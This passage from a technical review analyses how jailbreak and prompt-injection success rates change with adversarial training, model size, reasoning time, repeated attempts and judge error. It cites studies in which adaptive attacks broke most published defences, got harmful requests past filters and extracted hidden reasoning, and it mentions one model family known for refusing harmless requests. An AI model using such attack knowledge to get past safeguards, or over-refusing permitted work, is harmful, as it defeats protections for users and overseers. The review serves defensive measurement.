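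Howe and colleagues also measured how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. At every model size, doubling the training computation less than doubled what the attacker needed. They describe this as an advantage for the attacker, which it is in terms of computation, but it does not imply a floor on attack success. Suppose the attacker needs 10 times more computation after the defender uses 100 times more for training. An attacker with a fixed amount of computation will then succeed less and less often as training continues, even though one whose computation grows as fast as the defender's will succeed more and more often. The attacker's advantage also shrank as models grew, and if that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more computation than defending it.

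### Larger models

Size alone is an unreliable defence. Before any adversarial training, GCG's success rate on film reviews fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to under 20% against the largest. On spam, the attack did better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models, which had already had safety training, refused harmful questions more reliably under attack. Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from each safety training example.

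*Risk Under Pressure*, which measures attacks by the computation they use, found that the benefit of size depends on the attack. It tested chat models on 200 harmful requests and gave each attack up to 10 steps per request. Besides GCG, the attacks were the rewording attack PAIR and a set of ready-made templates. These are the results for Qwen2.5, with computation in trillions of arithmetic operations:

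| Parameters | GCG success | PAIR success | Template success | Computation for GCG to reach 50% | Computation for templates to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 99% | 99% | 20 | 8 |
| 3 billion | 81% | 97% | 98% | 174 | 13 |
| 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% | 400 | 23 |

GCG used twenty times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, but most of the increase came from running a bigger model rather than from the model being harder to break. GCG runs the target model many times at each step, and the largest model has about 14 times as many parameters as the smallest. Success rates for the attacks that need little compute barely changed. An attacker who can choose between methods would use the templates, so the template column is the better guide to the model's security.

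The same study tested Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at successive stages of training. Every attack succeeded against the original model, which had only learned to predict text. Training on example conversations cut the success rate of template attacks to 50%, but training on people's preferences between answers raised it to 67%, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers raised it to 90%. These results show that a developer can lose robustness by continuing to train for something else. They are not evidence about what happens as defence effort grows, because the later stages aimed mainly to make the model more useful.

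Safety training can also make one attack less successful and another more so. *Risk Under Pressure* compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra reinforcement learning for safety. The extra training lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% and hardly changed the templates' rate (86% to 83%), but it raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. The training had used hostile prompts in ordinary language, while GCG produces strings that look like nonsense. The success rate of the strongest attack on each version fell from 98% (PAIR) to 83% (templates), a drop of 15 points, compared with 23 for PAIR alone.

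The attacker's compute budget can reverse the robustness ranking of two models. Against PAIR, the version without the extra training was more robust at small budgets but less robust at large ones. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a mathematical model of repeated sampling, predicts that such reversals can occur when some prompts are much harder to break than others.

One plateau in *Risk Under Pressure* came from increasing the attacker's budget instead of the defender's. The researchers used GCG to find strings that broke a small open model, then tried them on a larger one, Qwen3-8B. Success on the larger model rose quickly and levelled off at 15%, and more work on the small model did not help beyond that point. This plateau favours the defender, but it does not show whether the 15% would fall with more defence effort. An attacker could also get past it by switching methods.

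These figures come from small models, a small automatic judge and attacks that were not adapted to any defence. They are better evidence of how differently attacks respond to the same change than of how low attack success can go.

### More time to reason

Reasoning time is a convenient form of defence effort to study because researchers can increase it without retraining the model. Zaremba and colleagues varied it in two OpenAI models from 2024, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text. The attacker used this block to try to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. In another set, the model answered a question using a web page in which the attacker had planted instructions.

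With attacker effort held fixed, attack success on the arithmetic tasks tended to zero as the models reasoned for longer. This held when the attacker filled the block with many worked examples of the wrong answer, and when an automated attacker made up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. Planted instructions on web pages also stopped working in most settings. In some cases success rose before it fell, apparently because a model that hardly reasons cannot follow the attacker's instructions either. A tester who stopped too early could wrongly conclude from that rise that reasoning makes a model less safe.

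Longer reasoning did not always help. On misuse requests with unclear answers, the automated attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Reasoning also introduces two weaknesses. One attack persuades the model to think less, and models sometimes get stuck in long, unproductive trains of thought. In most settings, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones.

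The researchers also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The attackers looked for prompts that worked at each level. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other levels.

| | Lowest level | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
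| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The bottom row seems to flatten at around 20%, but each figure rests on 80 prompts and could easily be 9 points too high or too low. The top row better measures how often a person who can adapt will succeed. It implies that about one attempt in 11 worked at the lowest reasoning level and one in 23 at the highest. Reasoning roughly halved the chance of success per attempt, which is useful, but the rate stayed far above the near-zero rates on arithmetic.

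The plateau was clearer for images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* points out that altered images fooled a version of o1 46% of the time at first and still 39% at the longest reasoning shown. Zaremba and colleagues counted every wrong label as a successful attack, so some of that 39% is ordinary error. The plateau also seems to depend on the model's training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* tested an open reasoning model with 20 billion parameters that gained little robustness from thinking longer. Longer reasoning helped much more after the part of the model that processes images was retrained to withstand alterations. A plateau under one kind of defense can therefore disappear when the defender adds another.

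Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, forcing each to reason for between 100 and 16,000 tokens. On QwQ-32B, longer reasoning cut the success rate of prompt injections from about 65% to 25%, and the success rate of attempts to extract a secret from the developer's instructions from about 40% to 20%. Qwen3-8B complied with plainly harmful requests about 30% of the time at every reasoning length. The prompts were fixed, so a determined attacker would do better. The constant 30% probably reflects both unclear cases and the model's training, since longer reasoning will not necessarily lead a model to refuse requests it has not learned to refuse.

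Longer reasoning made attacks more successful when the attacker could read the reasoning. Wu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reasoning contained the forbidden material, regardless of the final answer. By this measure, the share of prompt injections that one model (R1-Qwen-14B) resisted fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. Their explanation is that every extra token is another chance to write something forbidden. Under this threat model, longer reasoning therefore works like extra attempts for the attacker. If each token carried an independent risk of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one slip would be 0.1% for 100 tokens and 15% for 16,000.

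How much unsafe reasoning matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a secret or dangerous instructions can take them from the reasoning. One who wants an agent to send an email gains nothing from reasoning that the agent does not act on, unless the agent can use tools while it reasons. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they could call outside software in the middle of their reasoning. One model, Phi-4-reason, resisted every injection at 100 tokens of reasoning but only about 87% at 8,000. The models had no real tools, so this is weak evidence about commercial agents. Hiding the reasoning helps only in part, because in a public contest people got each of two OpenAI models to reveal its hidden reasoning at least 10 times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

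*Climbing the Hill* (2026) tested a much newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, against an attacking model trained with reinforcement learning. The attacker trained against a series of OpenAI models that ended with Terra, and was then tested on AgentDyn, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents. A single attempt succeeded 19.4% of the time when Terra used low reasoning effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. Within ten attempts, the success rates were 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6%.

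These rates are still falling, but slowly. They come from one attacker that the researchers did not retrain for each setting, and retraining might have narrowed the gap further. The rates contrast sharply with those for the planted web pages in Zaremba and colleagues' study, where the attacker only added simple instructions to say one word. The attacker here had learned from earlier successes against the same model. Three settings are too few to tell a floor from slow decay, but at this pace, more reasoning alone would not bring the rate near zero.

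### Attacks designed for the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to re-test 12 published defences, most of which originally had attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose a method from automated searches, reinforcement learning, gradient-based attacks and human attackers, and they checked the successes by hand. The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most of the defences.

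Attack success against two defences that reword the prompt to keep the model on the user's task rose from as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks to above 95%. Against Meta SecAlign, which trains the model to ignore injected instructions, it rose from 2% to 96%. Circuit breaking failed on every request. Three of the four filters that screen for suspicious text let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. MELON, which runs the model twice and compares its actions, let through 76% when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% when the attacker knew its design.

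Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computation and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. Their figures therefore describe A(b, d) when b is large and d is one published defence. Even a 96% success rate is no evidence of a floor, because it does not show what would happen if the defender kept working. The figures do undermine the opposite claim, because they show that a 1% or 2% rate against old attacks had given the defenders almost no information about A(b, d) for an attacker who adapts.

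An attack success curve that falls to zero against a fixed set of prompts may only mean that the model has learned to handle those prompts. Nasr and colleagues note that in earlier work on images, adversarial training gave real robustness only when the trainers kept generating new attacks against the current model, and then only against the kind of attack they used. Howe and colleagues trained in this way, which makes their falling curves more credible than most, but their results for strings at the start of the prompt also show that robustness was limited to the kind of attack used in training.

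People were still better attackers than programs. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the defences and tasks, the researchers' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded on all of them. Automated attacks alone can therefore give a success rate well below what people would achieve. The comparison somewhat favours people, though, because it sets one search against hundreds of attackers, only one of whom had to succeed.

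### The gap between attacker and target

Human attackers may not keep this lead. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested how success changes when the target becomes more capable than the attacker. They used language models as attackers in over 600 pairings with 29 target models, after retraining 22 open models to remove their refusals so they would agree to attack. Each attacker tried four published methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each, and the researchers kept the best method's result for each pair.

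To measure capability they used MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. They turned each score s into log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), and defined the capability gap as the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. For most targets, success followed an S-shaped curve. It stayed high while the attacker was more capable than the target and dropped quickly once the target pulled ahead. The median curve was

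ln(A/(1 − A)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79,

where A is the attack success rate. An attacker equal to its target succeeds 31% of the time on this curve. The curve for the Qwen2.5 family also closely matched success rates against OpenAI and Google models that the researchers had not used to fit it.

They then estimated how a person would do against future models, giving the person an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. Putting four possible target scores into the formula gives these rates:

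| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success of the human attacker |
|---|---|
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2.3% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

If this forecast is right, success for an attacker of fixed ability tends to zero as models improve, with no floor. The formula allows no other result, because it has no constant that would let the rate settle above zero, whereas the formula for image classifiers had one that forced it to. The data are also too coarse to test the forecast at the lower end. At gaps below −3.5, the median curve predicts about 0.1%, but Panfilov and colleagues report only that success did not exceed 20%. With 50 requests per pair, the smallest nonzero rate they could observe was 2%.

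The forecast also uses an exam score to measure both attack and defence. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training, and the forecast excludes them. One of these families was also known for refusing harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend. So capability explains much of the variation among models, but what developers do with a model can matter as much.

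Human attackers can also improve. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people learn and reuse successful tricks on other requests, which their four methods do not capture. They found that stronger methods shift the curve so that attacks succeed across wider gaps. Attackers can also get help from language models. Models' attacking ability rose in nearly direct proportion to their exam scores, so each new open model without refusals gives attackers a stronger tool against every system already in use.

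If attackers' models improve as quickly as the targets, the gap between them stays the same, and so does the predicted success rate. For equally capable attackers and targets, that rate would stay at 31%. This is the plateau that appears when b grows in step with d.

Each successful attack may do more damage on more capable models. Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models and found that this penalty shrinks as models improve. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while the stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Expected harm can therefore stay the same even if attacks succeed less often on newer models, because the attacks that still work preserve nearly all of the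 model's capabilities.

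## Repeated attempts: how a small rate grows

An attacker whose first attempt fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts follows the same formula as in the earlier 1/d example:

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Measured success rates usually climb more slowly than this, because some requests are much harder to break than others.

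### Two hundred attempts on Claude Opus 4.6

The developer of the Claude models, Anthropic, published success rates at two budgets in the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is a safety report that accompanies a new model). An adaptive attacking program from Gray Swan hid instructions in material that the model read while working. It had up to 200 attempts at each goal, and the 200-attempt rate is the share of goals that it reached at least once. In one setting the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, and in the other it wrote code. These are the results when the models could reason at length before acting:

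| Setting and model | 1 attempt | 200 attempts | 1 attempt, with safeguards | 200 attempts, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical interface, Opus 4.5 | 28.0% | 78.6% | 17.3% | 64.3% |
| Graphical interface, Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Coding, Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3% | 70.0% | 1.6% | 25.0% |
| Coding, Opus 4.5 | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Coding, Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

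If every attempt on Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface had succeeded independently 17.8% of the time, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%, and 200 would have reached almost exactly 100%. Some goals must therefore be far harder than the average suggests. The attacker could also learn from its failures, so its later attempts should have been better than its first.

The shortfall may also have occurred because the attacker got stuck on some goals and kept trying variants of one bad idea. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a success rate over N attempts is meaningful only if the attempts genuinely differ, and recommends counting how many distinct responses they produce.

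The 200-attempt rates for the graphical interface are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 goals and the attacker reached 11 of them. With so few goals, the true share of reachable goals could be anywhere from about 50% to 95%. Anthropic's browser test gives firmer evidence that some scenarios are easier to attack than others, because it had 389 scenarios with 10 attempts each. Against Opus 4.5, 6.4% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, the attacker would have broken 48% of the scenarios, but it broke only 19%.

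### Why the average follows a power law

Hughes, Price and colleagues measured this growth over many more attempts in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). They took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and sent models up to 10,000 versions of each, randomly altered in superficial ways that left the request readable. They checked by hand every answer that their automatic judge flagged. A single plain request succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.6% of the time. With 100 altered versions the rate was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate rose from 0% with one plain request to 50% with 10,000 altered versions.

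Across text, images and audio, the results roughly followed

−log(attack success rate) = c × N^(−k),

where c and k are constants for each model and type of input. Once the success rate is high, the left side is close to the share of requests still unbroken. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the final rate, at 7,200 or 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates at 100 and 10,000 attempts imply a k of about 0.28. If the curve continued, success would reach about 88% at 100,000 attempts and 93% at a million.

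For a few models, the attack success rate seemed to level off at large N, and Hughes and colleagues traced this to their grading. The program stopped attacking a request when the automatic judge flagged a success. If a person later overruled the judge, the request counted as unbroken, even though the program had not made the remaining attempts.

The chance that a single request survives N attempts falls exponentially with N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this on the same data and showed how the average over requests can still follow a power law. After N attempts, the attacker has probably broken the requests whose p is well above 1/N but not those whose p is well below it, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. If the share of requests with p below a small number x is proportional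 to x^a, the unbroken share falls as N^(−a).

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in N implies a matching concentration of very hard requests near p = 0. Llama 3 8B had no such concentration. The attack succeeded on every request within the budget, and success rose faster than a power law.

A common choice for the spread of p is the Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) and whose average is a/(a + b). Here b is a shape parameter, and N is the attacker's budget. A request survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N, and multiplying the density by this factor simply changes b to b + N. The average share still unbroken is therefore

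[Γ(a + b) × Γ(b + N)] / [Γ(b) × Γ(a + b + N)] ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × N^(−a),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A smaller a means more very hard requests and slower growth. With a = 0.3, ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share in half.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built a forecasting method called SABER on this model. A tester makes n attempts at each request, estimates a from the number of successes per request, and calculates

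unbroken share after N attempts = unbroken share after n attempts × (n/N)^a.

SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict success at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points. It assumes that any request with no success in 100 attempts is unbreakable. In one test on GPT-4.1-mini, the simpler method forecast 77% and SABER forecast 89%, while the measured rate was 93%.

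This is good accuracy for a tenfold extrapolation, but each fitted value of *a* applies only to one attack, model, judge and set of requests. The form of the curve is also in dispute. *Escaping Alignment* tested two small models with up to 10,000 attempts and found that the exponent kept rising with N. Beyond the range used for fitting, the Beta forecasts of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of 1.7 for one model and nearly 2 for the other.

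### Requests that never break

Suppose a share z of requests has p exactly zero. However many attempts the attacker makes, success can't exceed 1 − z:

success after N attempts = (1 − z) × [1 − average of (1 − p)^N over the other requests].

A model alone is unlikely to have an attack success rate of exactly zero, because a model that samples its words at random usually gives even a very unlikely answer some probability. A rate of zero is more plausible when the software around the model blocks the attack. In the tests of LLMbda, for example, most of the attacks needed a tool call that the agent's plan would never include.

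The Opus 4.6 figures for the graphical interface could arise whether or not some goals are unbreakable. If per-attempt success rates vary across goals according to a Beta distribution with a ≈ 0.29 and b ≈ 1.35, no goal is unbreakable, and the overall success rate is 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% within 200. A set of 14 goals gives the same figures if three are unbreakable and the other 11 each break on 22.7% of attempts.

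| Attempts | All goals equally hard | Beta distribution | Three of 14 goals unbreakable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 10 | 86% | 50% | 73% |
| 200 | 100% | 79% | 79% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 89% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 100% | 94% | 79% |

The match is not evidence for either explanation, because many two-parameter curves can pass through two points. Success rates at intermediate budgets would help, but only if they were measured on many more goals. The choice of formula can also settle the question in advance. For example, *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) fits success against the attacker's computation with a saturating exponential, a curve that always levels off.

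Repeated failures can lower the upper bound on an attack's true success rate, p, but they can't prove that p is zero. The chance of no success in n independent attempts is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A tester who sees no successes in n attempts can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that p is below about 3/n. In *Escaping Alignment*, up to 43 of 400 requests had no successful attack under the stricter ways of judging. Even if each of those requests had withstood all 10,000 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.03% at the same confidence level.

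The same rule applies to Opus 4.6 in the coding setting, where all 200 attempts at each goal failed. This puts an upper bound of about 1.5% on the success rate per attempt for any one goal. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts would fail 200 times in a row 82% of the time, but would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts 63% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* describes this problem at a larger scale, where a jailbreak that fails thousands of times in testing may still work after a million attempts.

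Pooling the coding goals gives a tighter bound on the average success rate. The 200-attempt rates for earlier models are multiples of one fortieth, so the test probably had 40 goals and 8,000 attempts in all, which puts the average rate per attempt below about 0.04%. A few goals could still be much easier to break than the average. If all 40 goals held, up to 7% of similar goals could still be breakable within 200 attempts. These bounds are approximate because an adaptive attacker's attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for a later model in 129 scenarios, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%.

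The bounds also apply only to attacks like those tested. An earlier version of the graphical-interface attacker had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning. Anthropic and Gray Swan then switched to a stronger attacker, whose success rate against the same model was 28.0% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200 attempts.

### Polynomial and exponential growth

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, study what happens when no request has a p close to zero. They derive the unbroken share after many attempts as

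C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN),

where C is a constant and ν describes how many requests are nearly as safe as the safest ones. The safest requests get a safe answer with probability e^(−μ) per attempt. If μ is zero, some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, and the unbroken share falls as a power of N, which they call polynomial growth in attack success. If μ is above zero, the exponential factor eventually dominates. For example, if every request breaks at least 1% of the time, at most 0.004% of requests should survive 1,000 attempts.

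In their experiments, adding an optimised attack string to the prompts made success grow much faster than a power law for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. A stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law even under attack. Halder and colleagues call a positive μ "irreducible unsafe mass", but it is irreducible only in the sense that even the safest request sometimes fails for a given model and attack. This is different from a rate floor, because further training might still lower μ.

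*Escaping Alignment* offers a simpler explanation for the exponential growth. Every finite test set has a hardest request. Once the attacker has probably broken all the others, the unbroken share follows that request's chance of remaining unbroken, which falls exponentially with the number of attempts. With 400 requests and a lenient judge, this stage began after about 100 attempts on one small model. A fast final rise on a small benchmark may therefore reflect the number of requests in it.

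### Many different prompts

A deployed model mostly faces many different prompts, not one request repeated thousands of times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If n queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

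1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ).

Much of this risk often comes from the few worst queries, and a larger deployment contains worse ones. Let Q(n) be the success probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) roughly follows a power law in n, so a tester can fit a line to the ten worst queries in a small test and extend it to larger n. Suppose one query in 100 exceeds 0.01%, and one in 1,000 exceeds 0.1%. Then −log₁₀ Q(n) falls from 4 to 3. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in n, one query in 100,000 will exceed about 2%.

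The tests used Claude models and 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other harmful answers.

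The forecasts assume that future queries resemble the test queries, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that the estimator tends to overestimate risk, which is the safer error, but can underestimate it if the test missed a rare kind of query that often causes failures. An attacker who invents a new technique creates that situation.

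### What the curves can tell about a floor

All these curves plot success as the attacker makes more attempts against an unchanged defence, so they cannot directly show a floor on the success rate. Even a plateau at 79% doesn't imply one, since better defences might lower it.

Whether there is a floor depends on how defence work changes p across requests. If each round of work divides every p by ten, the attack success rate at any fixed budget tends to zero, as in the 1/d example. If the work fixes 98% of requests but never affects the other 2%, and attacks on those succeed easily, the rate settles at about 2%. Knowing the exponent a isn't enough to tell these cases apart, because a describes the hardest requests, while a floor would come from requests that stay easy.

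The safeguards on Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface cut the single-attempt rate by 45%. If they had cut every goal's rate by the same proportion, the Beta curve fitted above would give a success rate of about 75% after 200 attempts. The published figure is 57.1%. This suggests that the safeguards stopped some goals almost completely, although the difference is only two or three goals out of 14.

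Allowing many attempts can also hide progress. If the success rate on a goal falls from 10% to 2% per attempt, an attacker with 200 attempts still has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The 200-attempt success rate for the graphical interface was the same for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but the single-attempt rate fell from 28.0% to 17.8%, so the unchanged 200-attempt rate is weak evidence of a floor.

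In the coding setting, the 200-attempt rate fell from 70.0% for Sonnet 4.5 to 10.0% for Opus 4.5 and 0.0% for Opus 4.6. A fall at a fixed number of attempts is evidence against a floor. But these are only three models, which differ in more than defence effort, and Opus 4.5's zero rate in the graphical interface became nonzero against a stronger attacker.

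## Judging errors that look like a floor

Judging errors alone can make the measured attack success rate level off while the true rate keeps falling, because the judge counts some failed attacks as successes. The judge can also miss real successes.

### The arithmetic of a fallible judge

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it flags. Specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly passes. Flags on both kinds of answer add up to the measured rate:

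measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

A judge might catch 90% of real successes and wrongly flag 2% of refusals. If 100 of 10,000 answers are real successes and the rest are refusals, it flags 90 of the successes and 198 of the refusals. The true rate is 1%, but the measured rate is 2.88%.

| True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00% |
| 0.1% | 2.09% |
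| 1% | 2.88% |
| 10% | 10.8% |
| 50% | 46% |

Cutting the true rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, lowers the measured rate by less than one percentage point, so a developer could easily conclude that progress had stopped. When the true rate is above about 17%, this judge's misses outnumber its false alarms, so the measured rate is too low.

Solving the formula for the true rate gives the correction:

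true rate = (measured rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here (2.88% − 2%) / 0.88 recovers 1%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply this 1978 correction to language-model judges. They estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have also labelled, and account for the uncertainty of those estimates in the result.

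That uncertainty matters most when the true attack success rate is near zero. Suppose the 2% false-alarm rate comes from 200 hand-checked refusals, four of which the judge flagged as successful attacks. The judge's real false-alarm rate could then be anywhere from about 0.8% to 5%, so a measured success rate of 2.88% fits any true rate from zero to about 2.4%. Distinguishing a true rate of 1% from zero would take roughly 1,000 hand-checked refusals, even with unlimited test data.

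False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would count about 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 attempts each, even if the model never misbehaved. With a 2% rate and 200 attempts, the figure would be 98%. Both calculations assume independent errors. Real errors cluster on certain kinds of answer, so the inflation is usually smaller.

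*Escaping Alignment* reports hand labels for 500 answers from one of its 10,000-attempt tests on a small model. Two automatic judges had already graded these answers. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 answers that the more lenient judge alone had flagged were harmful, so most of the last requests to "break" under that judge were false positives.

### How often judges are wrong

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automatic judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers. One judge was a classifier trained for the task, and the others were small general-purpose models with short grading instructions. People found about 45% of the answers harmful. Gao's figures imply the following:

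| Judge | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% |

The same answers could yield a success rate of 3% or 53%. Gao did not tune the grading instructions, and larger judges may do better.

The correction formula helps little with the weakest of these judges. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the formula becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. For Qwen2.5-7B that number is about 0.16, so the correction multiplies any sampling error by about six.

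Gao suggests a simpler correction for the classifier, multiplying the reported rate by its precision, the share of its flags that are right. This works only if the test has about the same mix of harmful and harmless answers as the labelled sample. If the true rate were 1%, the classifier would report about 17%, and multiplying by its precision of 0.835 would still leave 14%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger human audit, in which people labeled 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The answers came from five attacks on four open models, and only about 22% were harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than guessing. In one comparison, the best-of-N attack, which relies on many attempts, went from the most successful to the least once the researchers corrected for false alarms. Agreement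 among several judges did not make a verdict reliable, because the judges often made the same mistakes.

The "coin flip" applies to contested answers. The audit left out every answer the first judge had marked safe, including the plain refusals any judge gets right, so it can't show how many real successes judges miss.

A judge's error rates also vary with the model under test. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It reports 46% for one and 60% for the other because its mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them. An evaluator therefore needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity for the model and attack being tested.

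### Answers that help nobody

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce an attack with a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4, and found the answers generally vacuous or incoherent. Earlier researchers had often counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a success.

StrongREJECT, a grading method, gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer from 0 to 1 by how specific and convincing it is. Five people rated 1,361 answers for comparison. Grading by searching for refusal phrases overstated the human score by 0.48 on average, compared with 0.01 for StrongREJECT. Answers that people had rated completely harmless still averaged about 0.04 under StrongREJECT, so even a good judge produces a small measurement floor.

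Nguyen and colleagues found the same problem in 2026. Attacks that translated the request into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when judged by a model following StrongREJECT's instructions. In 31 of 50 answers, one target model had just translated the request back into English.

Souly and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks lead to empty answers by damaging a model's abilities. They applied 37 jailbreaks to a model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome. The jailbreaks that were best at getting past other models' refusals tended to make this model's answers worse.

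Zhu and colleagues found that attacks reduce a model's performance less as models improve. The strongest attack they tested, found by automated search, reduced Opus 4.6's benchmark performance by only about 2% at its highest reasoning setting. The loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and about 40% in a preliminary test of a longer agentic task. The attack also got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's filters on three models.

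These tests used only Claude models and harmless biology questions, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past current filters. Even so, an evaluator can no longer assume that many non-refusals are worthless. An evaluator who applies a false-alarm rate measured on a 2023 model's rambling answers to a 2026 model could overcorrect.

### Success that has to repeat

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge called it harmful every time it was asked. They tested four attacks on five open models, with two safety classifiers as judges. They report that attack success fell by up to 30 percentage points when a prompt had to succeed more than once. Their detailed results show a drop of 12 to 24 points when ten verdicts had to agree instead of one. Success for PAIR, the rewording attack, fell from 96% to 80%.

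The judge caused the drop, which disappeared when the researchers removed the randomness from its verdicts. At the highest randomness they tested, another attack's success rate fell from 86% to 32% under the ten-verdict rule. The size of these effects is uncertain because some comparisons used only ten requests, so one changed verdict moved the rate by 10 points.

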